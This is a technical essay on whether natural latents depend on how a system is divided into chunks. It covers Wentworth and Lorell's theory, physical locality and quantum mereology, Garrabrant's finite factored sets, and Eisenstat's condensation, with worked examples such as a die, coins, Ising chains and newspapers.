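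One might reject this division because its second chunk is just the desired answer. We could require each chunk to contain some information of its own, as the die's chunks do. Then N is an exact natural latent over X1 = (N, u1) and X2 = (N, u2) whenever u1 and u2 are independent given N, and N, u1 and u2 together determine X. Whether u1 and u2 can both be informative depends on the distribution.

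- If X has finitely many equally likely states, it is enough that the number of states for each value of N be a product of two smaller whole numbers, such as 4 or 6.
- If the states have unequal probabilities, one must be able to arrange those for each value of N in a table with proportional rows. This is rarely possible exactly.
- If X still has a continuous distribution once N is known, suitable u1 and u2 always exist, because one can recode what remains of X as a uniform number and deal out its binary digits between them.

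The last case includes any yes-or-no question about a photograph with continuous pixel values, even a contrived one, provided both answers have positive probability. The answer is an exact natural latent over two chunks that each contain plenty of other information.

Another possible complaint is that the die's chunks record the half twice. They contain two bits each, four in total, although the die has only three bits of entropy. But prohibiting such repetition would go too far, because

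H(X1) + H(X2) − H(X) = I(X1;X2).

Any two dependent chunks repeat information in this sense, including two copies of a newspaper. If the issue and each of the two serial numbers were a single fair bit, the newspapers would have the same joint distribution as the die's chunks. The printer produces the issue twice, whereas the die's half appears twice only because we chose to describe the die that way, but we couldn't detect this difference from the distribution of the chunks.

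### The size of the chunks

Restricting the chunks to collections of familiar objects, such as coin flips, rules out these constructions but leaves the size of the chunks open. Wentworth and Lorell explain in *Natural Latents: The Concepts* why three single flips of a coin of unknown bias have no natural latent. Such a latent would have to be computable from the first flip, so it could only be a constant or the first flip itself. A constant fails because the flips are dependent, and the first flip fails because the other two do not determine it and remain dependent on each other once it is known.

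If Carol instead divides 1000 flips into two batches of 500, the bias is approximately a natural latent. The two cases differ in degree. With a uniform prior over the bias, one flip gives about 0.28 bits of information about it, out of about 0.63 bits for all three flips. One batch of 500 gives about 3.9 bits, out of about 4.4 for both batches.

For 1000 rolls of a die of unknown bias, Wentworth and Lorell recommend two chunks of 500 rolls over 1000 chunks of one. Any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias, so the weaker redundancy condition holds approximately even for single rolls. But the proven error bound grows with the number of chunks, so merging rolls makes the bound much tighter. Merging can also go too far. If one chunk contains 999 coin flips and the other contains one, any redund carries at most one bit.

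Wentworth and Lorell make a similar adjustment for the general properties of dogs. An individual dog may have three legs, so one cannot tell from a single dog that dogs usually have four. They therefore use large random sets of dogs as the chunks, with perhaps 1000 or 10,000 dogs in each.

### Information that only several parts carry together

Besides improving an estimate, larger chunks can make synergistic information redundant. Information is synergistic when several variables carry it jointly and none carries it alone. For example, neither of two independent fair bits alone gives any information about their xor, but together they determine it.

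Suppose a and b are independent and equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. Four witnesses record a, b, a + b and a + 2b, all modulo 3. Any two records are independent of each other and together determine the other two. If each record is a separate chunk, no natural latent exists, because pairwise independence makes a constant the only redund, and conditioning on a constant leaves the four records dependent. If the records are instead paired into two chunks, each chunk determines both a and b, so the pair (a, b) is an exact natural latent with about 3.2 bits. All three ways of pairing the records give this latent.

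A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post asked how their theory could handle such information in physical objects. The state of a single atom in a dog is equally compatible with a cat or an elephant, so "this is a dog" is not redundant across atoms. Larger pieces may reveal the animal, especially if they include its DNA. But the reader doubted that using larger pieces always works, because in a precisely engineered nanomachine, the exact position of one arm might be compatible with several states of the whole machine.

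Wentworth replied that the right redundancy condition was still an open research topic. Requiring every atom to reveal the dog is too strict, but requiring only that the dog remain recognizable after removing any single atom is too lenient. He would like an intermediate condition, such as most random samples of 2% of the atoms being enough, and a theorem that the atoms' distribution then takes a simple form. The obvious version of this theorem fails because xor can hide information so that any 2% of the variables recover it but a smaller set reveals nothing. Wentworth thought that this would require each variable to hold an exponentially large amount of information, so a reasonable limit on the variables' size might make the theorem hold.

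Such a limit would have to be very tight, because Shamir's secret-sharing scheme has the same all-or-nothing property with short variables. The scheme uses a random polynomial of degree at most k − 1 whose value at zero is the secret, and each participant receives the polynomial's value at a different nonzero point. Any k of these values determine the polynomial, while k − 1 leave every possible secret equally likely. If the arithmetic uses a finite set of about a million numbers, each of a million participants needs only about 20 bits, less than the 21 bits it takes to record an atom's position to one part in 128 along each of three axes.

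Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, discusses both the dog problem and Shamir's scheme. Ruthenis objects to any fixed sample size because a small connected region containing a DNA string carries far more information than the same number of atoms scattered through the body. Ruthenis proposes adding synergistic variables to the list. For every set of variables, one computes a new variable that carries as much information as possible about their joint state but none about any smaller subset of them. "Dog" could then be a natural latent over variables such as skull shape, a DNA string and the sound of a bark.

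On this account, redundancy also depends on background knowledge. A dog's head is good evidence of a dog if the object is known to be an ordinary animal, but weaker evidence if it might be a statue. Information that would otherwise take many features together to establish can therefore be redundant for someone who already knows the object is an ordinary animal.

Ruthenis's procedure searches a larger set of variables, but that set still depends on the variables it starts with. Starting with the three binary digits of the eight-sided die, the procedure adds the xor of each pair and of all three, making seven fair bits in total. Starting with another of the 840 descriptions generally gives a different seven. Ruthenis acknowledges that considering all 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets of n variables is computationally intractable. He also assumes that the right variables are supplied at the outset, and calls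 obtaining them "a deceptively major problem".

A reader of that post suggested listing the sets of atoms that are each sufficient to recognize a dog, and counting "dog" as redundant over that list. This avoids fixing a sample size. But the set of all the atoms is sufficient for any function of X, so every function is redundant over some list, and the choice of list would need the same kind of justification as the choice of division.

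Redundancy may also be the wrong requirement for some scientific concepts. Natural kinds are categories that reflect real structure in the world, and one family of philosophical theories holds that the properties of a natural kind frequently occur together. In *Synergic Kinds*, Martínez identifies this co-occurrence with redundancy, since observing some of the properties makes observing the others less informative. He argues that natural kinds don't require redundancy, and that scientists increasingly treat groups of properties without it as natural. If he is right, even an ideal division into small parts could leave out concepts that science needs.

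### Fixing the pieces

The answer depends much less on the division if one first fixes a list of pieces and requires every chunk to be a collection of whole pieces. Suppose the pieces of the eight-sided die are its three binary digits. The natural latent then consists of the digits that the chunks share. If they share none, the chunks are independent and the only natural latent is a constant. Of the 35 ways to split the die's faces into two equal halves, only three, one for each digit, can then be natural latents.

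In the larger example of Carol's coin, the choice of batches does not matter once she has accepted the individual flips as the pieces. She can divide 2000 flips into two batches of 1000 in about 10⁶⁰⁰ ways. Reordering the flips does not change their distribution, so the bias is a natural latent with exactly the same errors for each of these divisions.

Wentworth and Lorell expect approximate agreement of this kind in many physical systems. One of their examples is the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each tend to point the same way as their neighbours. When this tendency is strong, most of the grid settles into a common direction, which can be measured from any large enough region. Single magnets make poor chunks because neighbours influence each other directly, but many choices of large, well-separated regions give approximately the same latent.

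They make a similar argument about the features used to recognize dogs. Fur, face, genome and bark all pick out much the same cluster of animals, so it should matter little which of them are used. This is good evidence that the concept is robust to the choice among those features, but it cannot justify starting with them. If one counts every possible division, robustness does not distinguish between candidates. For the eight-sided die, each of the 35 halves is the natural latent under exactly 18 divisions of the kind in the table, ignoring the order of the chunks.

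Even when the pieces are fixed, different groupings of them can have different latents for good physical reasons. Wentworth and Lorell describe two gas-filled cylinders whose pistons push against each other. Two separate regions of gas in the same cylinder have the same temperature, pressure and density. Two regions in different cylinders must have the same pressure, but their temperatures and densities can differ. If the cylinders can exchange heat but their pistons do not touch, the regions share temperature instead. Alice and Bob therefore have to agree on which regions to compare as well as on the pieces. This requirement is modest, because they could make both comparisons and learn both latents.

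Agreement on the pieces is harder to derive from the mathematics. If any function of X can be a chunk, the division determines which function of X becomes the natural latent, and the distribution rules out none of them. A list of pieces removes most of this freedom, but someone has to choose the list, and the die's binary digits are only one of 840 equally good descriptions. Jenner and colleagues say that many practical settings may have one intuitively right choice of variables, but they call this extremely speculative and see no good theory for finding such variables. Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics strongly favours one way of dividing the world.

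## Whether physical locality supplies the division

Wentworth's 2023 reply to Jenner, Lang and Chan was only a few sentences long, but it contains an argument with the following steps.

1. Physics is local: what happens in a small patch of spacetime depends directly only on what happens in neighbouring patches.
2. An agent's senses do not mix the states of patches that are far apart.
3. Reasonable descriptions of the world therefore keep distant patches separate, and differ only in how they describe the state of each patch.
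4. Describing a patch's state differently is a recoding within chunks, which leaves the natural latents unchanged.
5. All reasonable descriptions therefore lead to the same natural latents.

Wentworth's example of an unreasonable description uses variables that each combine the states of five scattered patches. The fourth step follows from the definitions. The claim about the senses has exceptions. For example, a magnetic resonance scanner records spatial frequencies, so each raw number depends on a whole slice of the body. A computer undoes this mixing before a radiologist sees the picture, but it can do so only because its programmers knew how the scanner mixes the data.

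Even if the argument succeeds, it supplies only patches. Someone still has to decide how to group them into chunks, and Wentworth and Lorell give a second argument that this choice matters little.

### Many groupings with one latent

The systems in which Wentworth and Lorell expect many groupings to give nearly the same latent differ in what has to stay fixed.

| System | What one can vary | What stays fixed | The latent |
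|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated gas near equilibrium | Which regions or which moments to compare | The molecules' positions and velocities as the variables, and enough separation in space or time | Energy |
| Strongly coupled Ising model | The place, size and shape of the regions | The single magnets as pieces, and enough distance between regions | The common direction |
| Dogs as a cluster of animals | Which properties to examine | The list of candidate properties | Whether an animal is a dog |

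In the gas, collisions soon erase every detail of the molecules' motion except the energy, which is conserved. States at two distant moments are therefore nearly independent given the energy, which can be calculated from either state. Two distant regions at one moment also have a natural latent, because the temperature is nearly uniform. In the Ising model, the strength of the coupling matters more than the choice of regions. When the coupling is weak, distant regions are nearly independent and a constant is the natural latent for all of them. The dog example uses what Wentworth and Lorell call "thingspace", an imaginary space with one axis for each property a thing can have, so choosing properties means choosing axes.

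Their example of a wooden chair shows the limit of this robustness. The chair's parts at one moment share its position and orientation. The states of the whole chair at different moments share its shape, but not its position if people move it. The two groupings use the same patches of spacetime but have different latents. As with the two gas cylinders, an agent can learn both sets of latents, but locality does not determine which grouping to use.

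The temperature of the gas can also be recovered from non-local variables, though Wentworth's argument does not require this. In an ideal gas of identical molecules at rest as a whole, the velocity components are independent given the temperature, and all have the same normal distribution around zero. Rotating the list of velocities, so that each new variable mixes molecules from all over the container, leaves this distribution unchanged. Any large batch of the new variables still reveals the temperature, and separate batches are still independent given it. Mixing distant patches preserves the shared information here but destroyed it in Jenner and colleagues' two-particle example, so the effect of a non-local description depends on the distribution.

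### Reasonable descriptions that are not local

One of the three critics replied that physicists often use non-local variables. They describe a large collection of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it. Each displacement depends on the positions of all the particles. Astronomers do this for the solar system, whose members can be billions of kilometres apart.

Wentworth could answthat such descriptions are convenient for calculation but are not what he means by reasonable. He would then need a reason to count only local descriptions as reasonable. One possible reason is that local variables give simpler laws. Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017), in *Locality from the Spectrum*, mention four particles on a line that interact only when they touch. One can also describe them as two particles moving in a plane, but their interactions are then no longer local.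 But simplicity can also favour a non-local description, such as one that uses the centre of mass and separation of two bodies that attract each other. The centre of mass moves at a constant velocity, and the separation obeys an equation of its own.

The critic's other objection was that many local changes of variables, applied to overlapping neighbourhoods, can add up to a global one. Suppose, for example, that the first magnet in a row of 1000 is equally likely to point up or down, and each later magnet agrees with its left-hand neighbour with probability 0.9999. The left and right halves of the row share about 0.9985 bits of information, and the direction of the 500th magnet is an approximate natural latent.

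We can now replace each magnet's direction, starting from the right-hand end, with a record of whether it agrees with its left-hand neighbour. Each step involves only two adjacent magnets and is easy to undo. But the agreements are independent of one another and of the first magnet's direction, so the two halves of the new list share no information, and their natural latent is a constant. The direction that nearly all the magnets had in common now appears only in the first entry. The same thing happens in a two-dimensional grid, because turning over every magnet leaves all the agreements unchanged.

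Every new variable in this example is local, but recovering the direction of the last magnet requires all 999 agreements. Limiting the number of steps in the recoding excludes such cases. Suppose the recoding takes k rounds, and in each round a patch mixes with at most one adjacent patch. Each new variable then depends only on patches at most k places away, and each old patch can be recovered from new variables within the same distance. The recoding affects a large region only near its edges. A latent therefore survives if it is natural over the chosen regions both when they are widened by k patches and when they are narrowed by k patches. Wentworth and Lorell expect this kind of robustness in physical systems, so their second argument partly repairs the first.

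The repair shows that two descriptions related by a few local rounds have the same latents, but not whether to start from the magnets or from the agreements between them.

### The charge of circularity

The dog example also seems circular. The general properties of dogs determine which animals count as dogs, but one has to know which animals are dogs to find those properties. Wentworth and Lorell reply that every clustering problem has this form. The reader mentioned earlier still objected that we pick properties such as fur and bark only because we already know about dogs, so the choice of properties depends on the concept it is supposed to explain. The reader preferred the example of thermodynamics, which began with observations about heat and arrived at the concept of entropy only later.

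Wentworth answered with a pair of equations, x = f(y) and y = g(x), each of which defines one unknown in terms of the other. If g is the inverse of f, the second equation repeats the first and the definition is circular. For example, x = 2y and y = x/2 have infinitely many solutions. But x = 2y and y = x − 3 have only one, x = 6 and y = 3, even though each unknown is still defined in terms of the other.

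Clustering works the same way. Suppose six animals have shoulder heights of 20, 24, 28, 60, 64 and 68 centimetres, and we guess that there are two groups with average heights of 20 and 30. Assigning each animal to the nearer average puts the two smallest in one group and the rest in the other, and the groups' actual averages are 22 and 55. The 28-centimetre animal is now nearer to the average of the smaller animals, so it moves to their group. The averages become 24 and 64, and further repetition changes nothing. A different first guess can lead to a different result, but Wentworth expects there to be few stable results.

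This answers the worry about animals and their general properties, but not the reader's objection. Both equations use the heights as data, but neither determines which property to measure. If the same six animals' coats score 1, 9, 2, 8, 1 and 9 for darkness, clustering by darkness groups the first, third and fifth animals together. Wentworth conceded that this choice of property is a separate degree of freedom. He expects robustness to the choice of axes to do "load-bearing work" here, but that robustness holds only among properties already on the list.

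Locality could reduce this freedom. If each chunk is a region of space with everything in it, nobody has to select fur or DNA from its contents. But dogs move, so a fixed region of a room may contain fur at one moment and air at the next, which makes it a poor source of redundant information about the dog. A region that follows the dog's head would be much better, but defining it requires a way to find the head, which brings back the circularity that fixed regions avoid.

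### What a quantum system's energies determine

Calling physics local presupposes a division into separate things, because an interaction can be between neighbours only relative to such a division. In quantum mechanics, physicists have studied whether the laws themselves determine which division makes them local. The topic is called quantum mereology, after the branch of philosophy that studies parts and wholes.

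The state of a quantum system is a vector in a Hilbert space, and an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how the state changes over time. Dividing the system into subsystems means writing its Hilbert space as a product of smaller ones. Carroll and Singh (2020), in *Quantum Mereology*, point out that a four-dimensional Hilbert space can be split in infinitely many ways into two qubits, which are systems with a two-dimensional space each. Without preferred variables, Hamiltonians differ only in their spectrum, the list of energies the system can have. These subsystems are not chunks in the sense used so far, and the starting point is a law of motion instead of a probability distribution. The results therefore test the premise that physics is local, not the theorem about natural latents.

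Cotler and colleagues asked whether a Hamiltonian's spectrum determines a division in which each interaction involves only a few subsystems. For most spectra, no such division exists. For example, ten qubits have 1024 energy levels, but a Hamiltonian whose interactions each involve at most two qubits has only 436 adjustable coefficients. Therefore, almost no list of 1024 energies is the spectrum of such a Hamiltonian.

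They argue that a local division, if one exists, is almost always unique. They prove two theorems about any fixed class of local Hamiltonians on a system of fixed, finite size. Two Hamiltonians in the class are duals if they have the same spectrum but differ by more than a relabelling of the subsystems and of the states within each.

- If, apart from some technical conditions, one Hamiltonian in the class has no duals arbitrarily close to it, then almost every Hamiltonian in the class has only finitely many duals.
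- Under similar conditions, almost all Hamiltonians in the class have the same number of duals. One example with no duals would therefore show that almost all have none. For this theorem the search for duals must include operators with complex coefficients that describe no physical system.

Neither theorem guarantees that a suitable example exists, so Cotler and colleagues looked for examples by computer. A randomly chosen Hamiltonian with pairwise interactions on ten qubits satisfied the condition for finitely many duals. To test the claim that there are no duals, they used a much smaller class of Hamiltonians, those for chains of six qubits in which only neighbours interact and every position follows the same rule. They ran 1000 searches, each with a new random Hamiltonian and a new starting point, and every search led back to the original Hamiltonian or a relabelling of it. This is strong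 evidence for short chains, but a search can miss solutions. The extension to larger systems is a conjecture, and the theorems do not cover infinite-dimensional spaces or interactions that are only approximately local.

"Almost all" also allows exceptions, including a quantum version of the Ising chain, which is among the most studied models in physics. Its Hamiltonian has one term that couples neighbouring magnets and another that acts on each magnet separately. One can instead describe the chain by variables that record whether neighbours agree, as in the row of 1000 magnets. Apart from the two ends of the chain, the Hamiltonian then has the same form, with the strengths of the two terms exchanged. Both descriptions are local, so locality gives no reason to prefer the magnets to the variables that record agreement.

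### Whether subsystems must be postulated

In *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?*, Stoica (2024) argues that the spectrum never fixes a unique division, even in the typical case. The argument resembles the earlier one about renaming the outcomes of an undivided X. Any transformation that leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged turns a good division into an equally good one. For ten qubits, such transformations have at least 1024 continuous parameters, while those that also preserve a given division have at most 31. The Hamiltonian therefore has infinitely many equally good divisions, and the number of extra parameters needed to select one grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

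The passage of time is one of these transformations. If the Hamiltonian determined exactly one division, the system's evolution would have to preserve that division. Subsystems that began without entanglement, the characteristic correlation between quantum systems, could then never become entangled. Real subsystems do become entangled, so a unique division could not be the one physicists use.

This does not contradict Cotler and colleagues' theorems, because the theorems treat two divisions as equivalent when the Hamiltonian has the same form in both. The spectrum can determine how many parts there are and how they interact without determining which features of the world are those parts. In *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, Stoica (2026) therefore reads their result as showing that the Hamiltonian has a unique local form. Stoica also reports that Ranard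 agreed in 2025 that "unique up to an equivalence" should not be used to mean "unique". The distinction has physical consequences, since for any two different divisions some state is entangled under one but not the other.

In 2025, Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio tried to remove the ambiguity by using the system's state as well as its Hamiltonian. Their construction also requires a list that specifies how entangled each subsystem would be in every possible state. Stoica objects that one can write such a list for any division, and compares the method to deriving the electron's mass by putting in its value by hand. The objection seems right, because the list contains the information that was missing, which makes it side information in the terms used here.

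Contrary to Stoica, Carroll and Singh hold that one can derive the division from the Hamiltonian and an initial state. They look for a split into a system and its environment under which the system behaves almost classically. Some of its states should stay nearly unentangled with the environment, and a quantity such as position should stay close to a predictable path. They measure the growth of entanglement and the spread in position as entropies, and choose the division for which the larger of the two is smallest. They fix the sizes of the two parts in advance, and find that most Hamiltonians have no division with nearly classical behaviour. They also describe the goal as finding the most useful division. This adds a criterion to the Hamiltonian, though one that refers to no particular object or concept.

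A simpler criterion is to make the interaction between the parts as weak as possible. Loizeau and Sels (2024), in *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum*, used it to divide random Hamiltonians into two halves, and the largest error in the energies fell exponentially as the systems grew. Random Hamiltonians have no parts built into them, so the method's success shows that weak interaction is less selective than it sounds. Loizeau and Sels call it an open question whether the best division is unique, apart from relabelling within each half. They also note that a system whose energies follow an exact normal distribution has no preferred elementary parts, because one can keep dividing it into smaller non-interacting systems.

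Infinite-dimensional systems give further reason for doubt. *Why the Hamilton operator alone is not enough* (2009) describes a continuous family of physically reasonable divisions for one Hamiltonian. Stoica adds that all quantum worlds with an ideal clock have the same Hamiltonian in suitable variables, even if their parts and interactions are quite different.

### Narrowing the choice and settling it

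The claim that locality narrows the choice of division is well supported. Even Stoica writes that Cotler and colleagues' construction severely restricts the possible divisions. The restriction is stronger if the layout of space is given. Most of the contrived chunks that can turn any function of X into a natural latent mix distant patches, and a list of patches excludes them.

The evidence is against the further claim that locality supplies a unique division. The Ising chain has at least two local descriptions, the chair has different latents over space and over time, and the Hamiltonian alone leaves a continuous family of divisions even in typical cases. Wentworth, however, needs only that the remaining divisions have the same natural latents, or at most a few different sets of them. Different choices of regions in a gas meet this standard, but the choice between magnets and agreements in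 the Ising chain does not.

He also does not have to derive space from a list of energies. Stoica notes that physicists infer the subsystems by finding out through experiments which measurements belong to which part. Agents can do the same if they already have instruments that respond to particular places. The premise about the senses therefore supplies information that the locality of physics does not.

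Cotler and colleagues offer a possible explanation of why agents might have such senses. An observer confined to a few subsystems would quickly spread over many others if the interactions were not local, so lasting observers may exist only in a local division. They note that strong, chaotic interactions could disperse an observer even in a local division. Their explanation also gives no basis for choosing between two descriptions that are both local. For the row of magnets, a compass can be used to tell the descriptions apart, because its needle responds to the direction of a nearby magnet. A detector that registered only whether neighbouring magnets pointed the same way would give the same readings if someone turned over every magnet in the row.

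## Whether the division can be learned from data or set by purpose

Like the theory of natural latents, methods that go back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl start from a list of variables. Given the list and the variables' joint distribution, these methods can often identify which variables influence which. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, objects that the results depend considerably on the list itself, not on statistics alone. For example, a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may reason well about the wrong variables. Garrabrant instead starts from an undivided set of possible worlds and a probability distribution over it, and looks for the variables in that set.

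### Variables from independence

Garrabrant treats a variable as a way of sorting the possible worlds into groups, one for each value. A factorization is a set of variables, called factors, such that every combination of their values corresponds to exactly one world. By Garrabrant's count, a set of eight worlds has 1681 factorizations. Of these, 840 describe the eight-sided die by three bits, 840 describe it by one bit and one four-valued variable, and one is trivial, with the world itself as its only factor. A set of 24 worlds has about 4.5 × 10²¹ factorizations, but a set of 23 has only the trivial one, because 23 is prime.

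The distribution can narrow this choice if we require the factors to be independent. Suppose a card shows a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, with these probabilities:

| | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Green | 0.18 | 0.12 |

There are three ways to sort the four states into two pairs: by colour, by number, or by putting blue 0 with green 1 and green 0 with blue 1. Garrabrant calls the last two pairs "bleen" and "grue", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour words. Each sorting gives a two-valued variable, and any two of these variables determine the state, so there are three ways to describe it with two bits. If the two bits in a description were independent, the probability of a blue 0 would be the product of the probabilities of its two bit values.

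| Description | Product for blue 0 | Actual probability | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and number | 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 | 0.42 | Yes |
| Colour and bleen/grue | 0.70 × 0.54 = 0.378 | 0.42 | No |
| Number and bleen/grue | 0.60 × 0.54 = 0.324 | 0.42 | No |

Someone given only the four probabilities, unlabelled and in any order, could still find the right pairs. An undivided distribution can therefore favour one description over the others. However, most distributions over four states, such as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, fit none of the three descriptions. If all four states are equally likely, all three fit.

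### From independence to order

Garrabrant also uses independence to argue that colour and number are more basic than bleen/grue. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factor, and one variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. Garrabrant proves that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every distribution that makes the factors independent.

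Suppose that colour and number are orthogonal, as their independence suggests, so that their histories share no factors. Number and bleen/grue together determine colour, so every factor in colour's history belongs to the history of number or of bleen/grue. Since none belongs to number's history, all belong to bleen/grue's. By the same argument, every factor in number's history also belongs to bleen/grue's. Colour and number therefore both come before bleen/grue. The argument still works if there are further hidden factors behind the card, and it does not depend on which words a language contains.

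It depends on treating an observed independence as orthogonality. When the four states are equally likely, each pair of variables is independent, but the three variables cannot all be orthogonal, so some of the independences must be coincidences. If they were all orthogonal, colour's history would have to lie within that of bleen/grue and also share nothing with it, which is possible only if colour is constant.

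Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate such coincidences with two fair coins and their xor. If one coin lands heads 51% of the time, the xor is no longer independent of the other coin. (Their text says it is no longer independent of the biased coin, but that independence holds as long as the other coin is fair.) In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an interview with Filan, Garrabrant acknowledged that an agent with no reason to favour any state may assign exactly the equal probabilities that create these coincidences. He suggested adding symmetries to the theory to deal with them, but had worked out only a fragment of this idea, so for now the method is least helpful to agents with the least knowledge.

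Comparing several environments can show that an independence is a coincidence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, among the distributions that make the factors independent, any independence that holds throughout an open region, however small, holds for all of them. Suppose the four states start out equally likely, and the probability of blue then rises to 0.7 while the two numbers stay equally likely. Number and bleen/grue are now dependent, but colour is still independent of each, so colour paired with either one still fits. If the probability of a 0 also changes, only colour and number fit. This comparison uses the same side information as the causal methods that compare labelled environments.

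### Why factors are not chunks

Even when the data determine the factors, those factors are not the chunks that a natural latent needs, because factors are independent and independent chunks have only a constant natural latent. Garrabrant notes that the variables in a causal model generally do not form a factorization in this sense. If one variable influences another, the factors are the source of the first and the extra randomness that enters the second. The rejected descriptions of the card are no better as chunks. Colour and bleen/grue share only about 0.024 bits of information, and they have no exact natural latent because all four combinations are possible.

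Factors could instead serve as a list of pieces from which to build chunks. For two copies of a newspaper, the ideal factors are the issue and the two serial numbers. The actual copies are overlapping collections of these pieces:

(issue, serial 1) and (issue, serial 2).

But someone who knew only the factors could equally well form the chunks

(issue, serial 1) and (serial 1, serial 2),

whose natural latent is the first serial number. The factors shorten the list of candidate latents, as the die's digits did, but they do not contain the fact that there are two sheets of paper with the same issue on each.

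The theory also treats a variable and its exact copy as one variable. Garrabrant told Filan that he sees nothing real in a variable beyond its information content. This is useful for reasoning about abstractions, where one variable is often a function of another. But a redund is information that appears in more than one place, and the theory doesn't distinguish those places when their variables are exact copies.

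Other obstacles are more technical. The main theorem covers only finite sets, and it is not known whether an algorithm can always decide which orderings follow from a list of independences. Factored space models, which allow the observation to be a function of hidden factors, can describe many more situations, but every distribution then has the trivial model with one factor and may have many others.

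### Ranking the divisions

One could instead search for the chunks directly by going through the possible divisions, computing the natural latent of each, and keeping the divisions with the most useful latents. Every function of X is an exact natural latent under some division, so the result depends on how one measures usefulness.

Small errors are therefore not enough. Preferring latents that contain more information also has a trivial solution. If both chunks are complete copies of X, the natural latent is X itself, and no other latent can contain more.

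A charge for repeating information in several chunks might seem to prevent this. Two chunks repeat I(X1;X2) bits, and for an exact natural latent N this equals H(N). With a charge of c for each repeated bit, the score of a division is

H(N) − c · I(X1;X2) = (1 − c) · H(N).

If c is less than 1, the two copies of X are still the best division. If c is greater than 1, the best division has independent chunks and a constant latent. If c is exactly 1, all divisions with exact natural latents tie.

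A preference for chunks with short definitions brings back Goodman's problem, because the length of a definition depends on the language. Grue has a longer definition than green in a language with words for blue and green, but a shorter one in a language with words for bleen and grue. Changing the programming language changes the length of any definition by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can easily exceed the difference between two short definitions.

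Stability across environments is a better criterion. Suppose that in a second environment the die's three binary digits are still independent, but equal 1 with probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Suppose also that each chunk consists of a half plus one further bit. Some divisions of this kind make Alice's half, with faces 0, 1, 2 and 5, a natural latent in the first environment, but none of them does so in the second. Only six of the 35 halves have a division of this kind that works in both. Three are the digits themselves, and the other three record whether two of the digits are equal. This criterion excludes most contrived latents without naming the desired ones, but it needs data from several labelled environments, and it still leaves a choice, here among six halves.

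### Condensation

The other approach is to say what the latents are for. Sam Eisenstat, who also worked on factored space models, introduced one such theory, condensation, in 2025. In condensation, the variables X1, …, Xn are given, and the goal is to find an efficient way to store the information needed to answer questions about them.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory by imagining an information desk. The clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a guest asks one or more questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with at least one of the relevant tags. The fetched notebooks must contain the answers, with as little total text as possible. It therefore helps to put shared information in a separate notebook. For example, a notebook on differential equations can be tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics.

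In the probabilistic version, the notebooks are latents. Λ_A is the latent that contributes to the given variables in the set A, and the latents that contribute to a given variable must together determine it. For a set Q of given variables, the conditioned score is

score(Q) = Σ H(Λ_A | all Λ_B for which B contains A and more),

where the sum covers every A that overlaps Q. Conditioning on the latents with more tags is legitimate because the clerk has to fetch them too. The score can never be less than H(X_Q), the joint entropy of the variables in Q, since the latents fetched determine those variables. A condensation is perfect if the score equals this minimum for every Q.

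Suppose the given variables are three copies of a newspaper. All three have the same national page, copies 1 and 2 also have the same local page, and each copy has its own serial number. Let each distinct page and each serial number be an independent fair bit. The table shows how many bits are needed for each of three ways to store the copies.

| Question about | Minimum | One notebook for everything | One notebook per copy | Separate notebooks for each page and serial number |
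|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Copies 1 and 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Copies 1 and 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| All three copies | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

Only the last method is a perfect condensation. The three copies have no natural latent because the national page, their largest redund, does not explain why copies 1 and 2 share a local page. Condensation represents both pages and records which copies contain each one.

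Eisenstat's agreement theorem compares two perfect condensations of the same given variables. For any set A of these variables, the latents in one condensation that contribute to every variable in A jointly determine the corresponding latents in the other, and vice versa. The individual latents need not match. For example, the notebook for copies 1 and 2 could contain the xor of the local and national pages, since anyone who fetches it also has the national page. The theorem guarantees agreement about the two pages together. A version with error terms covers condensations that are only approximately perfect.

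In 2026, researchers showed that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case. Let N be an exact natural latent over X1, …, Xn. Give N all the tags, and store each Xi under its own tag. Then

score(Q) = H(N) + Σ H(Xi | N) = H(N) + H(X_Q | N) = H(X_Q),

where the sum covers the variables in Q. The second equality holds because N is a mediator, and the last because N is a redund. The condensation is therefore perfect. If N′ is another natural latent over the same variables, it gives a second perfect condensation. N and N′ are the only latents that contribute to every given variable, so by the agreement theorem they determine each other.

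### When no perfect condensation exists

Demski points out that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately. Suppose the given variables are two independent fair bits and their xor. Any two of them are independent, so they have no shared information to put in a common notebook. If each variable has its own notebook, answering a question about all three requires reading 3 bits, although their joint entropy is only 2 bits. If only the two original bits are stored, and the xor's tag is added to both notebooks, a question about all three requires reading the minimum of 2 bits, but a question about the xor alone requires reading 2 bits instead of 1.

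The better method depends on which questions are more common, but a perfect condensation is optimal for every set of questions at once. Two agents who can achieve one therefore need the same list of questions but not the same priorities. When they can't, different priorities can lead to different latents.

The rule for fetching notebooks also matters. Demski finds it somewhat artificial and considers letting the clerk choose more freely. The arrangement that needs the least retrieval would then compress the answer to each possible question separately and fetch only that answer, which gives no reason to store shared concepts. He suggests that penalizing storage as well as retrieval might restore the incentive. As in the search over divisions, the interesting latents depend on the choice of penalties.

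Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, explores looser conditions than perfection. One example is a random walk, where the given variables are the positions of a randomly moving point at each time step. An agent can organize these by storing the position at some intermediate time, then a position within each of the two remaining intervals, and so on. Another agent may choose different times. Their latents do not match one to one, but each agent's latents can be determined fairly well from a few of the other's. Eisenstat asks whether this is the best agreement one can expect.

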